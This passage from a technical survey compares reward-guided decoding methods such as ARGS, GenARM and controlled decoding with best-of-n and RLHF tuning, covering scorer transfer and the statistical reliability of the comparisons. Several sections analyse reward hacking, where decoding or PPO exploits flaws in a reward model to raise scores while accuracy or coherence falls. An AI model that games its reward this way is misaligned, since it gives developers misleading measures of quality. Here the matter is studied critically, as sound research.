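With right-or-wrong rewards, the soft value limits the effect of many such errors. Suppose a scorer estimates success rates of 0.55 and 0.50 for two tokens that are equally good. Expected-reward guidance multiplies their odds by exp(0.05 · λ), which is 1.6 for λ = 10 and 148 for λ = 100. Soft-value guidance multiplies them by at most 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, however large λ is. It offers less protection when success is rare, because a small error can then make one estimate many times larger than the other.

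Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 because they thought policies beyond that point showed significant signs of overfitting. In the earlier comparison on MATH, expected-reward guidance exceeded this limit and soft-value guidance stayed within it. The limit isn't universal, because divergence adds up over tokens. The same total means a larger change per token in a short chat reply than in a long solution.

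### Fluent text that exploits the reward model

When Li and colleagues steered Mistral 7B with ARGS, the guiding reward model's score rose while another reward model's score fell, which suggested that decoding was exploiting the guiding model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports more recent results on two measures that were not used for guidance: Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for replies to HH-RLHF prompts, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. SEA, one of the methods in the table, uses the reward model's gradients to change the base model's logits directly.

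| Base model | Decoding | Gemini score | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unguided | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARGS | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CARDS | 8.41 | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SEA | 7.34 | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unguided | 7.66 | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARGS | 8.09 | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CARDS | 7.71 | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SEA | 6.89 | 30.7% |

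SEA often produces incoherent text, according to the paper, and Gemini rated its replies below unguided ones for both models. With the 8B model, SEA still answered more questions correctly than unguided decoding did, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that the prose was worse.

ARGS with the 3B model shows the opposite pattern. Gemini rated its dialogue higher, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.2 points. The standard deviation across four runs was about 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The 3B model was paired with a weaker reward model, which may have given high scores to wrong answers. The results could also reflect poor scores for unfinished text, and the table doesn't show which cause was responsible.

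The paper's clearest evidence of exploitation comes from best-of-n, which scores only complete responses. As n grew from 2 to 48 on MMLU-Pro's validation questions, the reward kept rising, while accuracy rose at first and then fell. A rare flaw in the reward can produce this pattern. If one response in 100 argues fluently for a wrong answer and scores higher than any correct one, best-of-4 returns such a response 4% of the time and best-of-48 returns one 38% of the time. Even so, best-of-64 reached 52.5% with the 8B model in the paper's main test, compared with 44.1% without guidance.

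Token-level guidance optimizes the same kind of reward model, so it faces the same risk, and the reward model can also make errors when scoring unfinished text. The paper's own method, GGRO, is the gradient-guided token insertion mentioned earlier. As the number of refinement rounds per segment grew from 1 to 8, GGRO's accuracy kept rising while its reward levelled off. The paper attributes this to comparing only a few candidates, which makes an extreme, mistaken score less likely. If that is right, the advantage might shrink with many more rounds.

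### How well the remedies work

A small candidate set removes the strangest tokens and loses little reward, as the similar results for 10 and 40 candidates suggest. A threshold tied to the top token's probability would work better than a fixed k, because it would leave a single candidate in the middle of a word and many at the start of a sentence. Guiding only at uncertain tokens has a similar effect. Neither method does much to prevent exploitation, because an argument that is scored too highly usually consists of ordinary words.

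Sampling instead of taking the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) reduced repetition in ARGS and lowered its reward only slightly. Sampling can also produce different responses to the same prompt, while greedy decoding gives only one. The diversity score doesn't measure this variety between responses. Even sampling loses variety when guidance is strong. In the story example, the guided model writes "promising" 94% of the time with λ = 10, so most users would read the same verdict. Khanov and colleagues also sampled with a temperature of 0.7, which strengthens the guidance. Dividing the scores by 0.7 turns a λ of 1.5 into 2.1 and also sharpens the base probabilities.

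Always choosing the highest-scoring option can even lower the reward. In the tree discussed earlier, the safe left branch has the higher soft value when λ = 1, so a greedy decoder always takes it and gets a reward of 0.1. Sampling with the same scores gets 0.112 on average, because it sometimes takes the right branch and reaches the better ending. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* likewise gives an example in which algorithms designed to maximize reward get less reward than algorithms designed to sample.

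Sampling protects fluency only if the base model's probabilities help determine which token is chosen. GGRO chooses the tokens it inserts using only the reward model's gradients. When GGRO sampled these tokens instead of taking the top one, incoherent tokens appeared more often, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 95% to 89%.

A limit on KL divergence catches extreme drift, but it doesn't control where the drift occurs. A limit of 10 over 200 tokens allows a divergence of 0.05 at each token, but it also allows 199 tokens to stay unchanged while one token with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 is forced, which contributes 9.2. A low divergence doesn't rule out exploitation either. For best-of-48, the divergence is at most 2.9, yet accuracy had already started to fall. A divergence of 2.9 can raise the frequency of a flaw from 1% of responses to 75%. Monitoring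 the divergence is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace an independent judge.

Larger blocks protect grammar, but they don't help when the reward model gives a fluent but wrong block the highest score. They can also reduce variety. In one experiment in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, a small language model completed strings of brackets. Blockwise best-of-K, with blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and 2 to 32 candidates, never beat backtracking on both accuracy and the number of different correct completions.

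Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, avoid scoring unfinished text altogether. Their method, energy-based decoding, starts with the best of four complete responses and revises it twelve times:

1. It divides the current response into twelve blocks and picks one of the boundaries at random.
2. The base model rewrites everything after that boundary.
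3. The reward model scores the new complete response.
4. The decoder accepts it with probability min(1, exp(λ · (new score − old score))).

The base model's probabilities cancel in step 4 because the base model writes the new ending. Scores are measured in standard deviations of the first four responses' scores, and λ is 3.5, so a revision one standard deviation worse than the current response has a 3% chance of acceptance. Like VGB, this method can undo an early mistake, and it targets the RLHF optimum, so the reward model's errors affect its outputs.

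The cancellation is exact only if the boundaries don't depend on the response, but in the method as described they depend on its length. A 120-token response has boundaries every 10 tokens, so the decoder can cut it after 30. If the new version has 240 tokens, its boundaries come every 20, so the decoder can't cut after 30 to reverse the change. Because of this and the small number of revisions, the method only approximates the optimum.

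Wang and colleagues tested energy-based decoding on five pre-trained models without instruction tuning. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, from 3.2 to 4.3. Power sampling, a competing method that uses no reward and favours responses already probable under the base model, lowered the score to 1.9 and also lowered the other four models' scores. Favouring probable text can therefore also harm writing. The gains from energy-based decoding partly reflect a weak baseline, since pre-trained models often continue a prompt instead of answering it. The method took an average of 205 seconds to produce an open-ended answer with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 9 seconds for ordinary decoding. Wang and colleagues tuned λ only between 3 and 5, which is too narrow a range to find where stronger guidance starts to do harm.

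## Reusing a trained scorer with another model

Developers replace their language models often, and training a new scorer for each one would cancel much of the saving from guided decoding. They would rather train one small scorer and reuse it. This works only if the scores stay useful when a different model finishes the text, and if a small scorer can accurately score a large model's text.

### What has to carry over

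A value function predicts how one particular model will finish a response, so the correct score changes with the base model. In the earlier lookahead example, "short" had an expected reward of 0.62 and "promising" 0.33, because the model followed "short" with the high-reward ending "and perfect" 60% of the time. Suppose a smaller model differs only in that it follows "short" with "and perfect" 10% of the time. Its expected reward for "short" is 0.27, so even an exact value function for the smaller model ranks the two words in the wrong order for the larger one. If the larger model gives both words equal probability and λ = 10, guidance picks "short" 35% of the time with the smaller model's expected rewards and 95% of the time with the larger model's.

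The soft value transfers better here. For "short", it is 0.67 with the smaller model and 0.85 with the larger one, compared with 0.34 for "promising" in both, so guidance picks "short" at least 96% of the time with either score. In general, if two models' probabilities for every completion differ by at most a factor c, their soft values differ by at most (1/λ) · log c. This guarantee is weak for long completions, because a 10% difference at each of 100 tokens can multiply to a factor of about 14,000, which allows soft values to differ by 0.95 when λ = 10.

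A transferred scorer doesn't have to predict the new model's rewards accurately, though. If the new model's reward is 0.2 higher than the old one's after every candidate, the error cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Blockwise selection requires even less accuracy, because only the ranking of the blocks matters.

A scorer trained on preference pairs is not tied to a base model in this way. Xu and colleagues note that this lets a developer pair GenARM's scorer with different base models. But its scores do not depend on how any of these models would finish a prefix, so they are only approximate for each model.

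Either kind of scorer may have to score unfamiliar prefixes when the new model writes in a different style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compared the tokens written by a reasoning model with those that smaller models of the same family would have picked in the same context. The choices differed mostly on stylistic words related to thinking patterns, and more often at the start of a sentence. The paper did not study scorers, but a scorer built on one of these smaller models would have to score the same unfamiliar phrases.

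### Matching vocabularies

GenARM multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by the scorer's, so both models need the same vocabulary. Suppose the base model has a single token for "promising" while the scorer splits the word into "prom" and "ising". The scorer's first pass then gives a probability for "prom", which could also begin "promenade". Scoring "promising" takes a second pass, and other candidates may need a different number, so the scorer can no longer rate the base model's whole vocabulary at once.

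A scorer that reads each candidate and returns one number is easier to adapt, because the decoder can convert the candidate to text and retokenize it for the scorer. But the scorer must then judge text that stops in the middle of a word, and a new token can change how the scorer tokenizes the preceding characters, which invalidates part of its cache. Fast implementations may also assume that the two models share tokens. For example, Zhou and colleagues place the 20 most probable next tokens after the prefix in a single scorer pass and block each candidate from seeing the others, which works directly only if every candidate is also a single token for the scorer.

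The problem nearly disappears when the scorer reads blocks or complete responses. For example, energy-based decoding scores only complete responses, and Wang and colleagues used it with Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Olmo models. The token-level experiments described below each used models from one family, so they provide little evidence about moving a scorer between families.

### Moving a scorer to a larger PaLM 2 model

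Mudgal and colleagues tested transfer to find out how often a provider would need to retrain a scorer when its base model changes. They trained their CD-Q scorers for PaLM 2-XXS and reused them with two larger models without further training. They used the length scorer with PaLM 2-S and the scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with PaLM 2-XS. They report that guidance performed about as well as best-of-n in both cases.

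The length result is less surprising. A block that ends the reply stops it from getting longer, whichever model wrote the block, so the correct ranking of blocks hardly depends on the base model.

The dialogue result is more impressive but harder to interpret. The same kind of scorer had failed to match best-of-n on PaLM 2-XXS, the model it was trained for. Moving to a new model shouldn't make a scorer more accurate, so something else must have narrowed the gap. Best-of-n may have got worse, because its reward model was also built on PaLM 2-XXS and may have scored the larger model's text less accurately. Mudgal and colleagues didn't include the best comparison, a scorer trained on PaLM 2-XS's own responses, which would have shown how much accuracy the transferred scorer lost.

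### Guidance on top of a DPO-tuned model

In another experiment, Mudgal and colleagues used the dialogue scorer to guide a DPO-tuned model that had played no part in the scorer's training. They used blockwise selection with K = 8 and put the total KL divergence from the original model at about 5, half from DPO and half from guidance. Guiding the untuned model to a similar win rate and divergence took K = 32. Tuning therefore cut the number of samples per block by three quarters, but it required the weight changes that guided decoding was meant to avoid.

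These figures fit the formula for blockwise selection. Each block adds at most 1.2 to the divergence when K = 8 and 2.5 when K = 32, so both totals correspond to about two blocks per reply. Adding the DPO and guidance divergences only approximates the total, because the exact total averages the log-ratio between the tuned and untuned models over the *guided* responses. Guidance favours responses that DPO has already made more likely, so this average is probably above 2.5.

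If tuning reached the RLHF optimum for a weight λ_tune and guidance then applied a weight λ exactly, the result would be the optimum for λ_tune + λ. But exact guidance requires the tuned model's soft values, and using the original model's value function instead can partly undo the tuning. In the earlier tree with a safe left branch and a risky right one, a model tuned exactly with a weight of 10 goes left only 0.2% of the time. Under the original model, the expected reward is 0.10 for the left branch and 0.05 for the right, so guiding the tuned model with these values raises the probability of going left to 0.4% for λ = 10 and to 27% for λ = 100.

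The practical loss seems to have been small in Mudgal and colleagues' test. With K = 4, blockwise guidance of the DPO-tuned model performed about as well as best-of-4 from the same model. So the scorer still worked on the tuned model's text, but it didn't improve on applying the reward model to finished responses.

### A 1-billion-parameter scorer for a 70-billion-parameter model

Zhou and colleagues tested whether Q♯ could steer models much larger than the 8-billion-parameter ones in their main experiments. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems. The vote takes the most common of eight answers.

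| Base model | Scorer | Single answer | Vote of eight | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | None | 45.6% | 55.6% | |
| Llama 3 70B | 1B | 46.4% | 55.5% | 3.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3B | 46.7% | 55.3% | 5.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 60.6% | 69.0% | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1B | 63.1% | 72.5% | 4.98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3B | 64.1% | 72.7% | 4.99 |

The 1B scorer raised Llama 3.1 70B's single-answer accuracy by 2.5 points, nearly as much as the 2.8 points that Llama 3.1 8B gained from a scorer of the same size. Tripling the scorer's size added another point. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, although testing both systems on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The gains for Llama 3.1 are plausible but uncertain, and those for Llama 3 could easily be due to chance.

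Zhou and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's voting accuracy fell because guidance made its answers more varied, which helps on hard problems but makes correct answers to easier ones less consistent. The drop is fewer than two problems out of 500, so it may not need an explanation.

These results don't show that a scorer transfers. Zhou and colleagues report that the first round of training data comes from the model that the scorer will guide, with 16 solutions to each problem. They discard problems that the model always solves or always fails. The 1B scorer for Llama 3.1 70B therefore learned from that model's own correct and incorrect solutions. The experiment tests whether a small scorer is enough, and it avoids the mismatch that Mudgal and colleagues' scorers faced.

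### GenARM with a 7-billion-parameter scorer

Xu and colleagues trained one 7B scorer on preference pairs, starting from Tulu 2 7B, and used it to steer the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Tulu 2, none of which had preference tuning. For comparison, they used the released DPO-tuned model of each size. They tested all the models on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2, first measuring how often a judge preferred each model's response to one from the unguided 7B model.

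| Steered model | GenARM compared with DPO tuning |
|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | Better |
| Tulu 2 13B | Nearly equal |
| Tulu 2 70B | Over 70% of DPO's gain |

The 70B figure depends on which responses the judge uses for comparison. Against GPT-4's responses, GenARM achieved about 50% of DPO's gain in raw win rate and over 60% in length-adjusted win rate. On the adjusted measure, best-of-16 with an ordinary 7B reward model beat both GenARM and the DPO-tuned 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the short responses best-of-16 selected, and GenARM won when the two methods were compared directly. GenARM also needs far less compute, since a 7B scorer adds only about a tenth to the computation in each pass of a 70B model, while best-of-16 generates sixteen responses.

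GenARM's advantage over DPO shrank as the steered model grew. The larger models may write text that the scorer can't score accurately, or DPO may benefit more from a larger model's knowledge. Training a 70B scorer on the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but it would take as much compute as the tuning that GenARM is meant to replace.

Two 7B scorers can also guide a large model together. Xu and colleagues trained one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then multiplied Alpaca 65B's token probabilities by those of both scorers, with an adjustable weight for each. Changing the weights produced responses with a range of trade-offs between the two goals. They had no 65B baseline because training one would have cost too much.

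### Whether judging is easier than writing

Zhou and colleagues expect small scorers to work because, for many tasks, evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. A reader can often check a proof that they couldn't have found. But token-level guidance requires the scorer to predict from an unfinished solution whether a stronger model will get the answer right, which may be harder than checking the finished solution.

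Their own results allow a rough comparison, because they also used the 1B scorer to rate complete answers.

| Use of the 1B scorer | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None, single answer | 69.1% | 43.9% |
| Guiding a single answer | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| None, most common of eight answers | 85.8% | 57.0% |
| Choosing the best of eight answers | 85.9% | 54.0% |
| Weighting the votes of eight answers | 88.5% | 59.2% |

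The scorer raised accuracy more by choosing among finished answers than by guiding a single one, but choosing required eight answers instead of one. An unweighted vote over the same eight answers did as well as the scorer's choice on GSM8K and better on MATH. Weighting the votes by the scorer's scores added 2 to 3 points. The small model's scores therefore contained some information about correctness that the unweighted vote did not use, but they were not reliable on their own.

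A scorer can help a model solve a problem that the scorer can't solve itself. In one GSM8K example, Shannon eats two cookies a night for 30 days, and a recipe makes a dozen. The unguided model calculated that she needs 60 cookies, then answered seven dozen without explanation. The guided model divided 60 by 12 and got five. A scorer could prevent this mistake without doing the division by learning that unexplained jumps often lead to wrong answers. This is one selected example, but such cues would explain how a 1B model can improve a 70B model and why the improvement is modest.

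Wang and colleagues varied the size of the reward model in energy-based decoding. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.0% with a 0.6B reward model and 72.2% with an 8B one, compared with 55.8% unguided. On programming problems, the larger reward model did worse than the smaller one with all three base models. Judging may have been easy in these experiments because the base models had no instruction tuning. With Llama 3 8B, the share of MATH responses that contained an answer in the required format rose from 3.2% to 28.5%, while accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%. A small reward model can evidently recognize an attempt at an answer, which is much easier than recognizing a correct answer.

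### Reasoning-trained models

Value-guided search comes closer to a test of transfer on reasoning-trained models, because its scorer was trained on a 1.5B model's completions but also guided 7B and 14B models. The larger models had helped write the partial solutions in the training data, so the scorer had already been trained on text in their style. The search beat a plain majority vote by 5.9 points with the 7B model and by 1.4 points with the 14B model. The 14B model also had half as many samples per problem, so its smaller gain may not be due to the mismatch with the 1.5B model.

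A scorer can also estimate each token's value from the base model's internal representations. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) measures how often a reasoning model succeeds after different next tokens from the same prefix, and tests whether a linear function of the model's representations can predict those differences. Such a scorer could be very small, because the base model would already have done most of the computation. It would also be the hardest to reuse, because another model's representations generally have a different meaning and often a different size.

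## Comparisons with best-of-n and with RLHF

Two alternatives to token-level guidance are best-of-n, which generates several complete responses and keeps the best, and tuning the model with RLHF. Best-of-n has usually produced better dialogue and answers to general instructions than guided decoding, though often with much more computation. Guided models have matched models tuned with PPO or DPO in several small tests, but some of those tuned models were weak.

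### Controlled decoding at equal divergence

Mudgal and colleagues compared both forms of controlled decoding with best-of-n, PPO, DPO and IPO, using PaLM 2-XXS as the base model. They measured how often each method's responses beat the base model's in helpful and harmless dialogue and in summaries of Reddit posts, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge.

Token-level guidance improved dialogue much less than the other methods did. Blockwise guidance raised the win rate well above that of PPO and IPO, but best-of-n raised it further. On summaries, blockwise guidance beat IPO and again trailed best-of-n. It matched best-of-n only when the reward was reply length. With that reward, even token-level guidance did better than the tuned models.

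These comparisons hold the KL divergence from the base model equal, but not the computation. At a KL bound of 2.9, best-of-n generates 50 complete responses, while a blockwise decoder with K = 6 uses about as much computation as generating six. Best-of-n's lead on dialogue and summaries therefore means that it gained more quality for a given KL divergence, but it may not have gained more for a given amount of computation.

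Because the divergences for best-of-n and blockwise guidance are upper bounds, these two methods' lead over the tuned models is, if anything, understated.

### The fixed-budget test

Mudgal and colleagues also compared blockwise guidance of the untuned model with best-of-K from a DPO-tuned model, again using length as the reward. Both methods had the same generation budget, sampling K texts in parallel, with K = 4, 8 or 16. Guidance achieved a better trade-off between length and divergence for every K, and its lead grew with K.

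The lead should grow with K, because an extra candidate helps blockwise guidance at every block but best-of-K only once. In the earlier model of a response with four independent blocks, raising K from 4 to 16 adds 2.9 to the reward under blockwise selection and 1.5 under best-of-K.

Mudgal and colleagues take the result to suggest that blockwise guidance is "strictly better than DPO", even with a fixed budget. A result on length can't support such a general conclusion, because length was also the reward on which their scorer did best. On dialogue, they gave both methods the DPO-tuned model and set K = 4, and the two tied. That test changed both the reward and the model, so it doesn't show which change removed the lead. Also testing best-of-K from the untuned model would have helped separate the effects of tuning and selection.

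### Why best-of-n is hard to beat

Best-of-n has a closer connection to RLHF than its simplicity suggests. Without ties, it multiplies a response's base probability by n · u^(n−1), where u is again the share of the base model's responses that score lower. This factor equals

n · exp((n − 1) · log u)

The best-of-n distribution has the form of the RLHF optimum, with log u as the reward, λ = n − 1 and Z(x) = 1/n. Best-of-n therefore samples exactly from an RLHF optimum, although the reward is based on a response's rank rather than its original score. Mudgal and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical result that best-of-n is also close to optimal for the original reward. Token-level guidance reaches its own optimum only with exact soft values, which no learned scorer provides.

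A response from best-of-n beats a fresh response from the base model with probability n/(n + 1) if the judge agrees with the reward model. This win rate is 80% for n = 4 and 91% for n = 10.

Best-of-n also has better information, because its reward model scores finished text, while a prefix scorer must predict how the text will end. In the earlier check on pairs of complete dialogue responses, Mudgal and colleagues' reward model ranked 70.9% of test pairs correctly and the CD-Q scorer 63.1%. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution, these accuracies correspond to correlations with true quality of 0.61 and 0.40. The gain from picking the best of n responses is proportional to this correlation, so selecting with the scorer would lose about a third of the gain. Scoring unfinished text is harder still. Liu and colleagues likewise name the accuracy of the value function as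 the main limit on guided decoding.

Making many choices per response can outweigh this handicap when the reward is response length, but apparently not for dialogue and summaries, where quality depends more on the text that comes later.

### PARGS and GenARM against best-of-n

Rashid and colleagues included best-of-10 in the PARGS experiments described earlier, with 100 prompts per task. The table gives mean rewards and, in the last column, win rates as judged by GPT-4, with ties counted as half a win.

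| Task and base model | Unguided | PARGS | Best-of-10 | PARGS against best-of-10, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 ± 0.28 | 2.36 ± 0.20 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 55.0% |
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF), Llama 2 7B | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 41.5% |
| Instructions (UltraFeedback), Zephyr 7B | −0.18 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 1.15 ± 0.08 | 38.5% |

Best-of-10 was clearly better on dialogue and instructions. PARGS led by 0.16 on summaries, which is well within the errors. Rashid and colleagues nevertheless report that PARGS was significantly better than every method except PPO on this task. A difference this small could be significant in a paired test, but only if the two methods' rewards were correlated at about 0.9 across prompts.

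GPT-2 Large may have been too weak for best-of-n to work well. If the base model rarely writes a good summary, ten samples may not include one, while guidance can produce a summary that the model would seldom write unaided.

Best-of-10 also used more computation on dialogue, where PARGS needs about 1.5 passes per token by the most favourable count. We can estimate how a smaller best-of-n would have scored by assuming that rewards are normally distributed. The best of two responses would then improve on a single response by 37% as much as the best of ten does.

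| Task | PARGS | Best-of-2, estimated | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2.36 | 0.74 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue | −0.88 | −0.84 | 0.17 |
| Instructions | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.15 |

PARGS therefore used about as much computation as two complete responses on dialogue and instructions, and about as much as twelve on summaries. By these rough estimates, best-of-10 used more computation than PARGS on dialogue, where it had a large lead, and the two methods might have been about even with similar budgets. On instructions, best-of-2 would probably have been at least as good as PARGS with slightly less computation, because PARGS's ten evaluations of the 1.3-billion-parameter scorer add almost as much computation as two passes through a 7-billion-parameter model.

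GenARM did better against best-of-n. In Xu and colleagues' tests with Tulu 2, it beat best-of-16 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters when the judge compared both methods' responses with those of the unguided 7B model. When the judge compared them with GPT-4's responses instead, best-of-16 had the higher length-adjusted score at 70B.

### Guided models against tuned models

The next table compares guided models with PPO and DPO on average reward. Each row has its own reward scale, so rewards can be compared only within a row. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) is a dataset of 349,000 training comparisons.

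| Guided method | Base model | Test | Evaluator | Guided | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | OPT-1.3B | SHP, 1,000 prompts | The guiding reward model | 5.98 | 5.88 | 5.65 |
| PARGS | GPT-2 Large | Summaries, 100 | Complete-response reward model | 2.36 | 2.41 | 0.81 |
| PARGS | Llama 2 7B | Dialogue, 100 | Complete-response reward model | −0.88 | | −0.79 |
| PARGS | Zephyr 7B | Instructions, 100 | Complete-response reward model | 0.21 | | −0.57 |
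| FaRMA | Llama 3.2 1B | Summaries, 100 | Complete-response reward model | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.08 |
| FaRMA | Pythia 2.8B | Dialogue, 50 | Complete-response reward model | 1.80 | 1.92 | 1.73 |

In most rows, the guided model is about as good as the better of the tuned models. The PARGS and FaRMA tests have errors of about 0.2, so they could have missed even a moderate difference. GPT-4 rated PARGS less favourably on dialogue, where PARGS scored 34% against DPO (counting ties as half), compared with 59.5% on summaries and 68.5% on instructions.

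The ARGS result looks stronger than it is. Khanov and colleagues used the same reward model to guide ARGS and to grade it, and its lead over PPO on that model's score was only 0.10. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as highly as PPO in 72.33% of cases, but this figure counts every tie in favor of ARGS. There is also evidence that tuning had damaged both baselines.

| Method | Reward | Diversity | Coherence |
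|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

The diversity score multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences in a response. DPO's score of 0.096 is what a text would get if fewer than half of these sequences were distinct. PPO's low coherence score means that its responses were less related to the prompt. They still earned nearly the same reward, which suggests that PPO may have exploited the reward model. Khanov and colleagues present the diversity and coherence figures as advantages of ARGS, but the figures could equally show that better training would have made DPO and PPO stronger baselines.

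Xu and colleagues tested ARGS against another DPO-tuned model and got the opposite result. They used LLaMA-7B, 300 prompts from HH-RLHF and responses of up to 128 tokens, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Guided method against DPO | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 26.9% |
| Transfer Q-star | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 33.7% |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
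| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 51.4% |

Only GenARM matched DPO. Xu and colleagues say that it slightly outperforms DPO, but the result is a tie because the sampling error with 300 prompts is about 2.8 points. They report an uncertainty of about 0.4 points on GenARM's score, which probably reflects repeated judging of the same prompts.

This DPO model had one pass of training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The released Tulu 2 DPO models were a harder test at large sizes, and GenARM's 7B scorer achieved only part of the gain that DPO gave the 70B model.

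Xu and colleagues also compared GenARM with two tuning methods that balance helpfulness against harmlessness. Rewarded soups tunes one model for each goal and averages the models' parameters. Multi-objective reinforcement learning retrains the model for each balance of the goals. On 500 prompts with Alpaca 7B, GenARM gave a better range of trade-offs than rewarded soups and a similar one to multi-objective reinforcement learning. Guidance has its clearest practical advantage when balancing goals, because changing the balance requires only two new weights at decoding time.

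### How far to trust the comparisons

The most serious problem is that the tuned models were weak. In the PARGS experiments, DPO lowered the reward on instructions from −0.18 to −0.57, so the guided model beat a model that scored worse than the untuned one. On summaries, DPO scored 0.81 with GPT-2 Large, far below PPO's 2.41. When Rashid and colleagues repeated the summarization task in 2025 with Llama 3.2 1B, DPO and PPO were level. DPO's poor results in the first study are therefore weak evidence about DPO in general.

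Grading responses with the reward model that guided decoding favours guidance over DPO, which doesn't directly optimize that model's scores. PPO does, so the ARGS comparison with PPO is fairer in this respect. Best-of-n can also benefit if the same model selects and grades its responses. This may have happened with best-of-10 in the PARGS comparison, although Rashid and colleagues graded PARGS with a different reward model from the one that guided it. GPT-4's ratings are a useful check, and they confirm best-of-10's lead on instructions. Its lead on dialogue is just under two standard errors, assuming that GPT-4 judged 100 pairs.

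A language model used as a judge has biases, and a bias towards length is the best documented in these experiments. When Mudgal and colleagues guided dialogue for helpfulness and harmlessness alone, the replies grew longer. When they added a penalty that kept the length unchanged, the win rate fell. The longer replies may have contained more useful content, or the judge may have favoured them for their length. Khanov and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of quality judgments, but agreement on average doesn't rule out a bias that favours one method. Direct human evidence is scarce. Rashid and colleagues asked people to compare PARGS with ARGS, controlled decoding and DPO on instructions, and PARGS won all three comparisons. The DPO model in that study was the one that had scored below the unguided model.

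The choice between average reward and win rate can also change which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose one method's response is better by 1 point on nine prompts out of ten and worse by 20 points on the tenth. It wins 90% of comparisons, but its average reward is 1.1 points lower. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that win rate is closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models in practice. Earlier theoretical work, which measured expected true reward, had suggested that best-of-n is suboptimal. Sriraman and Block prove that the alternatives from that work are themselves suboptimal under win rate. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking under either measure, and they propose a variant that provably prevents it.

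The methods also differ in the variety of their responses, which neither measure captures. In the FaRMA experiments, Rashid and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and measured their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. On dialogue, the overlap was 0.24 for FaRMA, 0.29 for the unguided model, 0.34 for DPO and 0.42 for PPO. CARDS matched PPO's reward, but its overlap was 0.86, so its responses to each prompt were nearly the same.

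Reported speeds depend heavily on who ran the test. Li and colleagues, who designed CARDS, found it about three times as fast as ARGS with LLaMA-7B. In Xu and colleagues' test, also with a 7B model, CARDS took 87.1 seconds to generate 128 tokens and ARGS took 7.7. Li and colleagues gave ARGS 40 candidates per token, which explains part of the reversal, and the rest presumably comes from differences in implementation and settings. Quality results also depend on the tester's choices. Xu and colleagues limited Transfer Q-star's rollouts to 20 tokens to save time, so the reward model often scored unfinished text, even though the method uses rollouts to avoid this.

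Most of these tests used short responses and models that were small or old even at the time. PaLM 2-XXS, GPT-2 Large, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B all date from 2023 or earlier. ARGS produced gibberish in longer answers, which suggests that short responses favour guidance.

Despite these objections, best-of-n still produces better dialogue responses than token-level guidance, since the result appears with different base models and with both reward models and language models as judges. The same data don't establish that best-of-n is better at equal computation. ARGS also appears weaker than competent DPO tuning. Better guidance methods match RLHF on small models with modest tuning, but the Tulu 2 results give some reason to doubt that this extends to large, well-tuned models.

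### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers control computation or evaluation more carefully, although in each case the researchers were testing their own method.

Hu and colleagues gave best-of-n and a block-level search as much computation as guiding every token. Guiding about 20% of tokens usually performed as well as best-of-8 with a quarter of the computation, and guiding between 20% and 40% performed as well as the block-level search with eight candidates. But Hu and colleagues used their own value model instead of an ordinary reward model to choose among the best-of-n responses. This removed best-of-n's usual advantage, so a stronger selector could change the result.

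Hu and colleagues also compared guided base models with the official instruction-tuned versions. For Qwen3, guiding 20% to 40% of tokens matched or exceeded the tuned version on most benchmarks. For Llama 3, the guided model matched the tuned version on harmful requests but not on helpfulness or honesty, which they attribute to the base model's lack of fluency. The tuned models are strong baselines, but the comparison favors the guided models, whose scorer was trained on rewards from a close relative of the reward model that graded the test. The tuned models' developers did not train them for that grader.

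*Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses one reward model to select responses for best-of-n and another to grade the results. The paper's method guides decoding with a DPO-tuned model and its untuned version. On the Skywork preference data, best-of-4 matched this method but needed roughly twice the computation. This saving is much smaller than the comparisons on length suggest, but it doesn't depend on having the same model select and grade the responses.

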